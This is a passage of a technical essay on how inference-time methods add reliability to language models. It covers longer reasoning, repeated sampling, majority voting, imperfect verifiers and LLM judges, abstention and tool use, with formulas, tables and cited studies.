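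A loss of 3.6% hardly matters to a model that fails a fifth of its problems, but by itself it would prevent a model from reaching one and a half nines. A simple calculation shows how this limits longer reasoning. Suppose that each further stretch of reasoning corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability l. After n stretches, the error rate is

E_n = E* + (E₀ − E*)·(1 − f − l)^n, where E* = l/(f + l)

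The error above E* falls exponentially, so at first each tenfold cut in total error takes a fixed amount of extra reasoning. But the total error settles at E*. If f is 20% and l is 0.2%, E* is about 1%, and longer reasoning stops helping at two nines. A model whose first answer was wrong only 0.1% of the time would get worse with more reasoning, until it also failed about 1% of the time. Both probabilities vary across real problems, so the calculation gives only the general pattern. Under these assumptions, reaching later nines through longer reasoning requires lowering the chance of spoiling a right answer, or stopping in time.

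Models do perform worse on some tasks when they reason longer, even when the questions stay the same. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories that require working out what each character believes. On the complex stories, accuracy was lower at higher effort settings and larger token limits. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens on one set of stories and 1,000 on another, so a developer can't fix one good length in advance. For models that reason about images, *MM-THEBench* (2026) found that longer chains contained more false statements, though less so in closed models such as Claude Opus 4.1. This is only a correlation, and harder images could explain part of it.

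## Repeated sampling and majority voting

A developer can run a model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers, instead of letting it reason for longer. Given enough attempts, even small models find a right answer to nearly every problem in some tests. The simplest way to choose a single answer is a majority vote. Voting adds nines with little compute on problems where the right answer is the most common one, but on other problems, more votes make the final answer more likely to be wrong.

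### How coverage grows with attempts

Coverage, also written pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured it on five tasks: school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F), programming contests (CodeContests) and bugs in real software projects (SWE-bench Lite). Models attempted each problem up to 10,000 times with the same prompt, and random token sampling varied the answers. The limit was 250 attempts for the software bugs, where each attempt is a long exchange with editing tools.

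| Model and task | Coverage with fewer attempts | Coverage with more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 82.9% (100 attempts) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Pythia 160M, MATH | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| Gemma 2B, CodeContests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

In the first row, the share of unsolved problems falls from 17.1% to 1.6%, so a hundredfold increase in attempts added slightly more than one nine of coverage. The test had 128 problems, so the 1.6% represents two failures. The DeepSeek result beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43% of the faults. But sampling can't find an answer that a model never produces. None of the eight Pythia models solved any programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts per problem, probably because they had seen little code in training.

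On the word problems, an attempt counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, so lucky guesses could inflate coverage. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the listed answer and found that over 90% used valid reasoning. The share was nearly as high for problems the model rarely solved. The larger Llama model matched the key at least once in 10,000 attempts on every problem except one, whose key was wrong.

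Several attempts by a cheap model can also cost less than one attempt by an expensive model. Five attempts per software fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per fault solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison relies on the projects' own tests to identify a working attempt among the five.

For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed

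−ln(coverage) = a·k^(−b)

This is the formula that other researchers fitted to training compute, with the number of attempts, k, in place of compute. At high coverage, each additional nine therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by 10^(1/b). The fit was less exact than those for training loss, and it was poor for the smaller Llama model's formal proofs.

### Why the average follows a power law

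On any single problem, failure doesn't follow a power law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is

(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so each additional nine takes about 2.3/p more attempts, where p is the success rate per attempt. At a success rate of 1%, the first nine takes 230 attempts and the second takes 230 more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern for individual MATH problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using Brown and colleagues' Pythia results.

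As with learning from examples, the power law appears only in the average over many such curves, here one for each problem. Suppose that, for small p, the density of problems with success rate p is

f(p) ≈ h·p^(b−1)

Here h is a constant, and a smaller b puts more of the problems close to zero. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫ h·p^(b−1)·e^(−pk) dp

Substituting u = pk turns this into

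h·k^(−b)·∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du

The remaining integral doesn't depend on k, so average failure falls as k^(−b). After k attempts, the model has probably solved each problem whose success rate is well above 1/k. The remaining failures come mostly from problems with success rates below 1/k, which make up h·k^(−b)/b of all problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild assumptions a power law in coverage requires success rates to pile up near zero in this way. If every problem has a success rate above some positive minimum, average failure falls exponentially instead.

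Their fitted exponents for Pythia on 128 MATH problems give the following multiples.

| Pythia model | Exponent b | Multiple of attempts per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.194 | about 143,000 |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 3,700 |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 3,100 |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 1,500 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 950 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 750 |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 500 |

Larger models start with higher coverage and need a smaller multiple of attempts for each additional nine, but the fit for the largest model still gives only 87% coverage at 10,000 attempts. By the same formula, it would reach 90% after about 20,000 attempts, 99% after 11 million and 99.9% after nearly 6 billion. These later figures are extrapolations, and the power law can't continue forever on a fixed set of 128 problems. Eventually nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest problem, and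 the average failure rate then falls exponentially, or stops falling if the model can't solve that problem at all.

Measuring b is difficult because a problem that a model solves once in a million attempts looks unsolvable after 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the whole distribution of success rates and use the number of problems with no successes to estimate the distribution's lower end. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to coverage.

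Coverage also improves faster with training compute when the model gets more attempts. In their separate study of Pythia's pretraining, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the compute exponent on GSM8K rose from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.375 for 10,000. Cutting the part of −ln(coverage) that training can remove by a factor of ten therefore takes about 180 million times as much compute with one attempt, but only about 460 times as much with 10,000. Forecasts were less dependable with 10,000 attempts, where the relative error in −ln(coverage) settled somewhere below 100%, compared with about 10% for one or a hundred attempts.

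### From coverage to a chosen answer

High coverage is possible with no ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, each random guess has a 0.75 probability of being wrong, so every eight guesses add a nine of coverage. After 24 guesses, coverage is 99.9%, but a single guess submitted as the answer is still right only a quarter of the time.

Coverage equals the success rate only if a tool, such as a proof checker, can identify the right answer whenever it appears. GSM8K and MATH have no such tool. Brown and colleagues tried three common ways of choosing an answer: the most frequent answer, the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, as the number of samples from the smaller Llama model grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage gained a full nine. But the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy, a gain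 of less than a hundredth of a nine.

Majority voting should plateau early. With 100 votes, an answer's share of the vote has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so the winner is already settled on any problem where one answer has a clear lead. More votes can change the outcome only where two answers are nearly tied. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples raises coverage but won't win the vote.

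### Voting on one problem

Suppose that a problem has two possible answers, and that the model gives the right one with probability p, which is above one half. The vote fails if at least half of the k votes are wrong. A particular sequence of votes with j wrong ones has probability p^(k−j)·(1−p)^j. Since p is larger than 1 − p, this is at most (p(1−p))^(k/2) whenever j is k/2 or more. There are no more than 2^k such sequences, and therefore

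voting error ≤ (2·√(p(1−p)))^k

The base is below 1 unless p is one half, so the error falls exponentially with the number of votes, and in the long run each additional nine takes the same amount of extra compute. Each nine takes about 10 more votes at 80% accuracy per vote, where the base is 0.8, and about 460 more at 55%.

If p is below one half, the same bound applies to the chance that the right answer wins. That chance shrinks exponentially, so the voting error tends to 100%.

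When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote without a majority. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) proves that with enough votes, the winner is the answer the model is most likely to give. For example, a right answer with 30% of the votes wins if the other 70% are spread across many wrong answers, but loses if one wrong answer gets 35%.

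### The limit on a mixed set of problems

A real workload contains problems on both sides of this line. Suppose that 90% of problems have a success rate of 0.8 per sample and 10% have a success rate of 0.3, with two possible answers each. A single sample then has an error rate of

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 25%

| Votes | Error on easier problems | Error on harder problems | Overall voting error | Problems with no right sample |
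|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 78.4% | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 83.7% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 90.1% | 10.8% | 0.4% |
| 19 | 0.16% | 96.7% | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| unlimited | 0 | 100% | 10% | 0 |

Majority voting can raise this model's accuracy to one nine (90%) but no higher, because its most common answer is wrong on 10% of problems. A second nine would require reducing that share to 1%. Coverage, by contrast, reaches almost four nines after 19 samples.

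The error is lowest at 19 votes and then rises slightly, because the harder problems go on getting worse after the easier ones have almost no errors left to remove. Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes for two groups of problems. Two extra votes can change the result only if the earlier votes were split as evenly as possible. Starting from K votes, the change in accuracy on a problem with success rate p is then proportional to

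(2p − 1)·(p(1 − p))^((K+1)/2)

This is a gain for easier problems and a loss for harder ones. If a share s of the problems has success rate p₁, above one half, and the rest have success rate p₂, below one half, the gain and the loss balance at about

K* = 2·ln[ s(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − s)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

In the example, K* is 19.1. Only some mixtures have such a peak. In others, accuracy keeps rising, keeps falling, or falls and then rises.

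Unlimited voting can be less accurate than taking a single sample. If half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.4, one sample fails 35% of the time and an unlimited vote fails 50% of the time. But a small improvement from training can matter a great deal to a developer who uses voting. Raising the success rate on a group of problems from 45% to 55% removes only about 18% of the single-sample errors there, but it changes the result of an unlimited vote from wrong to right on every problem in the group.

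Chen and colleagues observed this rise and fall when they gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5, an older model, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check, voting accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so voting settled on it. For another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56%, so voting settled on the wrong verdict.

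They also had the model discard answers it judged wrong before the vote. The problem remained because a filter with the same misconception as the model keeps the common wrong answer. As the number of samples grew, the filtered vote's accuracy also rose and then fell on AVeriTeC, while on school physics questions it fell and then rose.

### Errors that samples share

A developer who measured only the average error rate would expect voting to help far more than it does in the table. If every sample had an independent 25% chance of being wrong, 19 votes would reduce the error to 0.9%, slightly better than two nines. In the mixed example, 19 votes reduce it only to 9.8%.

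The difference comes from shared errors. Samples for any one problem are independent in this example, but across the whole set, a wrong first sample suggests a hard problem, so the second is wrong 34% of the time instead of 25%. This mild dependence is enough to cap voting at one nine, so a low correlation between pairs of errors doesn't show that voting will reach high reliability. The developer needs to know how many problems have a wrong majority answer, and at higher nines these are too rare to show up in a small test.

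Combining different models helps where their mistakes differ, because the panel's vote can be right on problems where a majority vote among one model's own answers would always be wrong. But some mistakes are common to several models. Vendrow and colleagues, for example, found three models that mixed up the order of two events. If each had an independent 85% chance of making this mistake, a majority vote among the three would be wrong 94% of the time. Voting can't reduce a panel's error rate below the share of problems on which its combined votes favour a mistake, and adding models with the same weakness doesn't lower that limit.

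### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most striking success on a task with no hard problems of this kind. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models could handle five or six disks before their success rate dropped to zero.

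The team, mostly at Cognizant AI Lab, made a separate request for every move. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the position it led to. For each move, the system kept sampling until one answer had three more votes than any other. It then passed the position from that answer to the next request.

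The effect of this lead-by-k rule is easy to calculate for two possible answers. Take any run of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, and its probability is p^(j+k)·(1−p)^j. Reversing every vote gives a run that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^j·(1−p)^(j+k). The first run is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever j is. The same ratio holds for the totals, so

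error = 1/(1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

Each additional vote by which an answer leads multiplies the odds that it is correct by p/(1−p), where p is the success rate per sample. At p = 99%, that factor is 99, which adds almost exactly two nines of reliability. The lead grows by 2p − 1 votes per sample on average, so reaching a lead of k votes takes about k/(2p − 1) samples when errors are rare.

| Success rate per sample | Nines per extra vote of lead | Average samples per extra nine |
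|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | about 2,900 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 28 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The rule is most efficient for models that are already reliable. It also takes extra samples only on contested steps, because voting on an easy step ends after k votes.

A puzzle this long requires many nines of reliability per step. With a 99% success rate per sample and a lead of three votes, each step has about six nines, but the whole puzzle would be solved correctly only about 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise that to 99%. GPT-4.1 mini had a lower error rate, on the order of one in a thousand for answers of ordinary length. At that rate, single samples would produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle, while a lead of three should give about nine nines per step.

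Every move in the actual run was correct. By the rule of three, the voted error rate for steps of this kind is therefore below about 3 in a million with 95% confidence, or about 5.5 nines of reliability. The remaining nines in the calculation depend on the formula and its assumption of equal, independent steps.

Meyerson and colleagues had checked that assumption beforehand by running the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps. No step went wrong both times. With about 10 errors per run, this is weaker evidence than it appears. Even if a step that had failed once had a 10% chance of failing again, a hundred times the average error rate, the two runs would have no errors in common about a third of the time.

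Preliminary experiments had linked very long answers and badly formatted ones to mistakes, so the team also decided before the full run to discard any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. A later analysis of the run showed that some steps were much harder than others. If errors had been independent, at most one or two steps should have had both of their first two votes wrong, but the team found many more when it included the discarded answers. The error rate rose to about 10% in very long answers, where the model often repeated the same reasoning. Because such answers were rare, removing them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding suspect answers did reduce the number of steps with two wrong votes, which matters more for voting than the average does.

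Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of votes, far more than any other. The model kept misreading a list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be the top disk on a peg and moved disk 13 onto it. Two wrong answers in the sample responses contained this move but gave different resulting positions, so the system counted them separately. This split probably helped the right answer win. Extra samples drawn afterwards still favoured the right answer, so the step was hard but the majority was not misleading.

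### How far the method carries over

The experiment tested only whether a model can carry out instructions a million times. The prompt gave it the full strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn and, on the turns in between, make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A short program could follow the same instructions without error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the puzzle because it isolates execution from planning.

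The division into single moves was essential. If one request had to produce m moves, two answers would agree only if all m moves matched, and the number of samples for each decision would grow as 1/p^(m−1), where p is the accuracy per move. At 99% per move, the whole job would take 2.7 times as many generated moves with 100 moves per request as with one, and about 23,000 times as many with 1,000. This calculation favours long requests, because it assumes that all the wrong answers compete as a single alternative. With single moves, a job ten times longer needs only one more nine of reliability per step, which adds about half a sample to each step at 99% per sample.

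Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which is easy for positions of the disks. But two correct pieces of software rarely match character for character, and two good summaries almost never do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether answers mean the same thing, but that model would make errors too. They also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the model's success rate and choose the required lead in votes before they started. For most work, a developer would have to estimate both from a sample of steps that someone has checked.

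The team tried a more general system on multiplication. Models had to divide each problem into parts as well as solve them, and they voted on each division, each partial answer and each way of combining the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This required more than following a given plan, but the answers were still exact numbers and the useful ways of dividing the problem are well known.

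Longer and more varied jobs are more likely to contain a step where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and requiring a larger lead to win the vote makes that wrong answer more certain to win. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being like this, and voting gets every other step right, a million-step job fails about 63% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt between samples, adding noise to it or mixing different models, so that a mistake caused by one wording does not win every vote. They did not need these measures in their experiment, and it doesn't show how well the measures would work on harder steps.

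## Selecting answers with imperfect verifiers

Unlike a majority vote, a verifier checks each answer separately, so it can pick out a right answer that the model rarely gives. If it accepts no wrong answers, as is nearly true of a proof checker, the success rate can approach coverage. Most verifiers accept some wrong answers, which limits how many nines repeated sampling can add. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, can miss unusual inputs.

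### Returning the first accepted answer

In the simplest system, the model samples an answer and the verifier checks it. If the verifier accepts the answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, the model samples another.

Let p be the success rate per sample, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f its false-positive rate. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability p·t and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)·f. After a rejection the system starts again with the same probabilities, so a returned answer is right with probability

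reliability = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts as

reliability × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample. More samples make it more likely that the system returns something, but they don't make the returned answer more reliable.

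Dividing the probability of a right answer by that of a wrong one gives the odds:

odds after the check = p/(1 − p) × t/f

A verifier therefore multiplies the odds of being right by t/f, so a ratio of 10 adds about one nine. Under the voting rule that Meyerson and colleagues used, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds in the same way.

If a model is right 90% of the time and a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the odds that an answer is right rise from 9 to 1 before verification to 90 to 1 after it. Accepted answers are therefore right 98.9% of the time, and the system needs an average of 1.1 samples to get one. Gaining a nine through training would take about 2,150 times the compute at a scaling exponent of 0.3.

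Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, but only if the model can try again. If t and f both fall by half, reliability stays the same and the system needs twice as many samples. Iyengar examined a language model that checked an agent's repairs on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, filtering lowered the share of tasks resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% because the verifier rejected correct repairs.

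### Adding a second check

A developer can require two verifiers to accept an answer before the system returns it. The second verifier multiplies the odds again, but its t and f must be measured on answers the first has already accepted. The table continues the example with a second verifier that also accepts every right answer.

| Second verifier | Wrong answers that pass every check | Reliability | Nines |
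|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 98.9% | 1.96 |
| Independent, same quality | 1% | 99.9% | 2.95 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers that passed the first check | 5% | 99.4% | 2.26 |
| Makes the same mistakes | 10% | 98.9% | 1.96 |

A verifier's false-positive rate on ordinary answers doesn't measure how much it adds to an existing check. A second verifier that has the same false-positive rate as the first can add another nine of reliability or leave reliability unchanged.

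### Why hard problems are worse

On a hard problem, the model produces many wrong answers for every right one, which gives the verifier many chances to accept a wrong answer. The table assumes that the verifier accepts every right answer.

| Success rate per sample | Reliability with a 10% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.9% | 9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 1% |
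| 10% | 52.6% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.001% |

Once p is small, most accepted answers are false positives. For every tenfold drop in the success rate, the verifier's false positive rate also has to fall about tenfold to keep the same reliability. This makes high coverage less promising, because the problems that a model solves only after thousands of attempts are at the bottom of the table.

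*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. Human experts regraded solutions that a verifier had accepted, and the share of false positives was higher for problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the share of false positives.

A low acceptance rate can show a developer that many of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the verifier's false-positive rate is 1%. If it accepts 5% of the samples on some problem, about 20% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it accepts only 1.1%, about 90% are.

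### Weak models and incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of imperfect verifiers on programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released as *Inference Scaling FLaws*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, each of which has an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended tests determined whether a program was right. For most models, they drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

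One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The small model CodeGen-6B wrote a version that also turned decimals into whole numbers. This incorrect version passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the relationship was close to linear. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model can't match its accuracy, however many samples it draws. For this reason, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

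Much of the gap came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. Better tests for those tasks would raise the ceiling, so the ceiling depends on the verifier as much as on the weak models.

The false-positive rate that Stroebl and colleagues report is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That rate falls as models get stronger, while f in the formula, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, rises. In Iyengar's analysis of the HumanEval data, f was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and show up only on unusual inputs.

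Both results can hold because a strong model writes few wrong programs. For example, a model that is right 10% of the time would reach 88% reliability with an f of 1.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time would reach 97% with an f of 31%. But the tests multiply the weak model's odds of being right by 67, a gain of at most 1.8 nines, and the strong model's by only 3, a gain of half a nine. A developer who upgrades the model and keeps the old tests will therefore gain less than the new model's raw success rate suggests.

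Verifiers that give a score are easier to adjust than pass-or-fail tests, which have no threshold to reset. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of the 19. After he reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often on only 9.

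### When wrong answers carry a cost

Benchmark accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as no answer. In real use, a program with a hidden bug can be much worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, none if no program passed the verifier, and a penalty of up to 8 points for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the scoring ignored the compute each attempt used. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

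Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B explains why. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. The formula gives a reliability of 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. The verifier accepts the first program for most easy tasks, so later attempts are mainly on hard ones.

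| Attempt | Share right among programs accepted on this attempt | Tasks answered so far | Share right among all answers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 58% | 82% | 79% |
| 3 | 42% | 88% | 76% |
| unlimited | 37% | 100% | 72% |

If a wrong answer costs c times what a right one is worth, another attempt pays only if the share right on that attempt exceeds

c/(1 + c)

If a mistake loses as much value as a success gains, this share is 50%, so two attempts are best. If a mistake loses four times as much, the share is 80%, which only the first attempt exceeds. At ten times, it is 91%, and even the first attempt isn't worth making. At 99 times, it is 99%, so every attempt needs two nines of reliability.

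Real tasks don't fall into two groups this neatly. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with further attempts for the Code Llama models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Judges that share mistakes

When no test suite covers a task, developers often ask another language model to judge the answer. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight such judges on MATH-500 and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each call went to a random judge. On MATH-500, a single call accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.8, which adds only a quarter of a nine.

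A majority vote over nine calls didn't help. It accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, so the ratio of the first rate to the second fell slightly. A third of the wrong answers had been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote is more likely than a single call to accept such answers. Extra calls lower reliability whenever they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On GPQA, nine calls accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, which improved the ratio by a factor of 1.4, or about 0.15 of a nine.

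Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistake when they choose the better of two responses. They summarise a panel of n judges by an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a ρ of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. However many judges are added, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 4.8 here.

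Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs, whereas three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach 98.2%. Because of the shared errors, voting added less than 0.1 of a nine instead of about 0.6.

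Some of these shared errors may come from wrong reference labels, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that random label noise barely changed the correlation among the ten open judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less than that of judges with 8% error.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The correlation between leading judges from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from one developer, but also among accurate models in general. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised grading models tended to err in the same places, so using one to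 back up the other helped little.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more varied but their votes less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy on the 400 pairs rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that the three best judges achieved without the others.

### Improving and combining verifiers

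A developer can raise the ceiling by using compute to check answers instead of generating more samples. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a language model judges long agent tasks better when it gives finer scores, repeats the evaluation and considers each criterion separately. Repetition averages out random variation between judgments, but it can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

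Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, found sustained gains when a model sampled many answers and checked them itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning tests this way. This is consistent with the ceiling Stroebl and colleagues described, which applies to a verifier of fixed quality, because the method scaled up the checking along with the sampling. With fixed verifiers, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that verifier-guided search beat plain repeated sampling at small sample sizes but fell behind it at large ones.

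Several weak verifiers can also be combined into a better one if their errors differ. Weaver, a method from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), combines the scores of many judges and scoring models. For an 8-billion-parameter model on college-level questions, the fitted accuracy curves level off at 74% for majority voting, 81% for a simple ensemble of verifiers and 85% for Weaver, while coverage levels off at 99%. Weaver closes nearly half of the percentage-point gap between majority voting and coverage but gains only about a quarter of a nine out of the one and a half available.

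The benefit also depends on the subject. In Iyengar's tests, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than an answer selected with a single judge call. This method depends on the very highest scores being reliable. If one type of wrong answer scores extremely well, drawing more samples makes the system more likely to return it.

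This assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. That is often true in mathematics and code, but a model that has never learned a fact may be unable to check it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that the models were better at checking these facts than generating them only within a certain range of exposure to the data.

### Declining to answer

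A system can also raise its reliability by declining doubtful cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the "reject option" that Chow analysed in 1970. The usual method is to give each answer a confidence score and return only answers above a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measures the result by the share of questions answered, called "coverage" (unrelated to pass@k), and the error rate among those answers. Accuracy on the answered questions alone can make an overcautious system look excellent, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems' error rates at equal coverage.

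A model that is right 90% of the time and has a perfect confidence score would need to decline only 9% of questions, all of them ones it would have got wrong, to reach about 99% accuracy on the rest. If the score were unrelated to correctness, declining questions wouldn't change the error rate.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured where real scores lie between these extremes. It tested small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and compared two scores: the average log probability of an answer's tokens, and the model's own verdict when asked to check the answer. The figures are for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

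| Confidence score | Error when answering 80% of questions | Share answered at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 36.9% | 0.9% |
| Self-check | 27.1% | 46.3% |

With the better score, the model had to decline more than half of the questions to reach its first nine. A 1.5-billion-parameter version could answer only 9.6% at the same error rate. The self-check was less useful on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to approve it when checking its own answer, just as two similar judges accept the same wrong answer. With the self-check, the 7-billion-parameter model still had 39.5% error when it answered 80% of questions. Ranking answers by their total log probability worked clearly better. It gave 37.5% error at that share and 25.7% when the model answered half of the questions, and it let the model answer many more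 questions at low error rates.

A developer also has to choose the threshold without overestimating the system's reliability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold on a labelled sample, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. Later nines require many labels. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 error-free answers, so if the system answers 46% of questions, the sample must contain about 6,500.

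Declining questions makes the whole workload more reliable only if a person or a stronger model handles them well, but declining early saves compute even if they don't. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that problems with low success rates also produce longer outputs, so a system that gives up on them can use those tokens on problems it is more likely to solve.

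## Tools, retrieval and formal checkers

A developer can also hand part of a task to another program. A calculator carries digits correctly, so a model that passes its arithmetic to one immediately stops making carrying errors, even if more training would have removed them only slowly. The gain in nines takes no extra training compute, but the developer gets it only once.

### What a tool adds

Suppose that a tool removes a share c of all errors. The error rate falls from E to (1 − c)·E, and therefore

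nines gained = −log10(1 − c)

| Share of errors removed | Nines gained | Training compute multiple for the same gain, at an exponent of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 210 |
| 90% | 1 | 2,150 |
| 99% | 2 | 4.6 million |

The share c is the product of three fractions: the fraction of errors that the tool can prevent, the fraction of those cases in which the model uses the tool, and the fraction of those uses that give the right result. If 95% of errors are arithmetic slips, a perfect calculator that the model always uses adds 1.3 nines. If the model uses it only 90% of the time, the gain drops to 0.84 nines.

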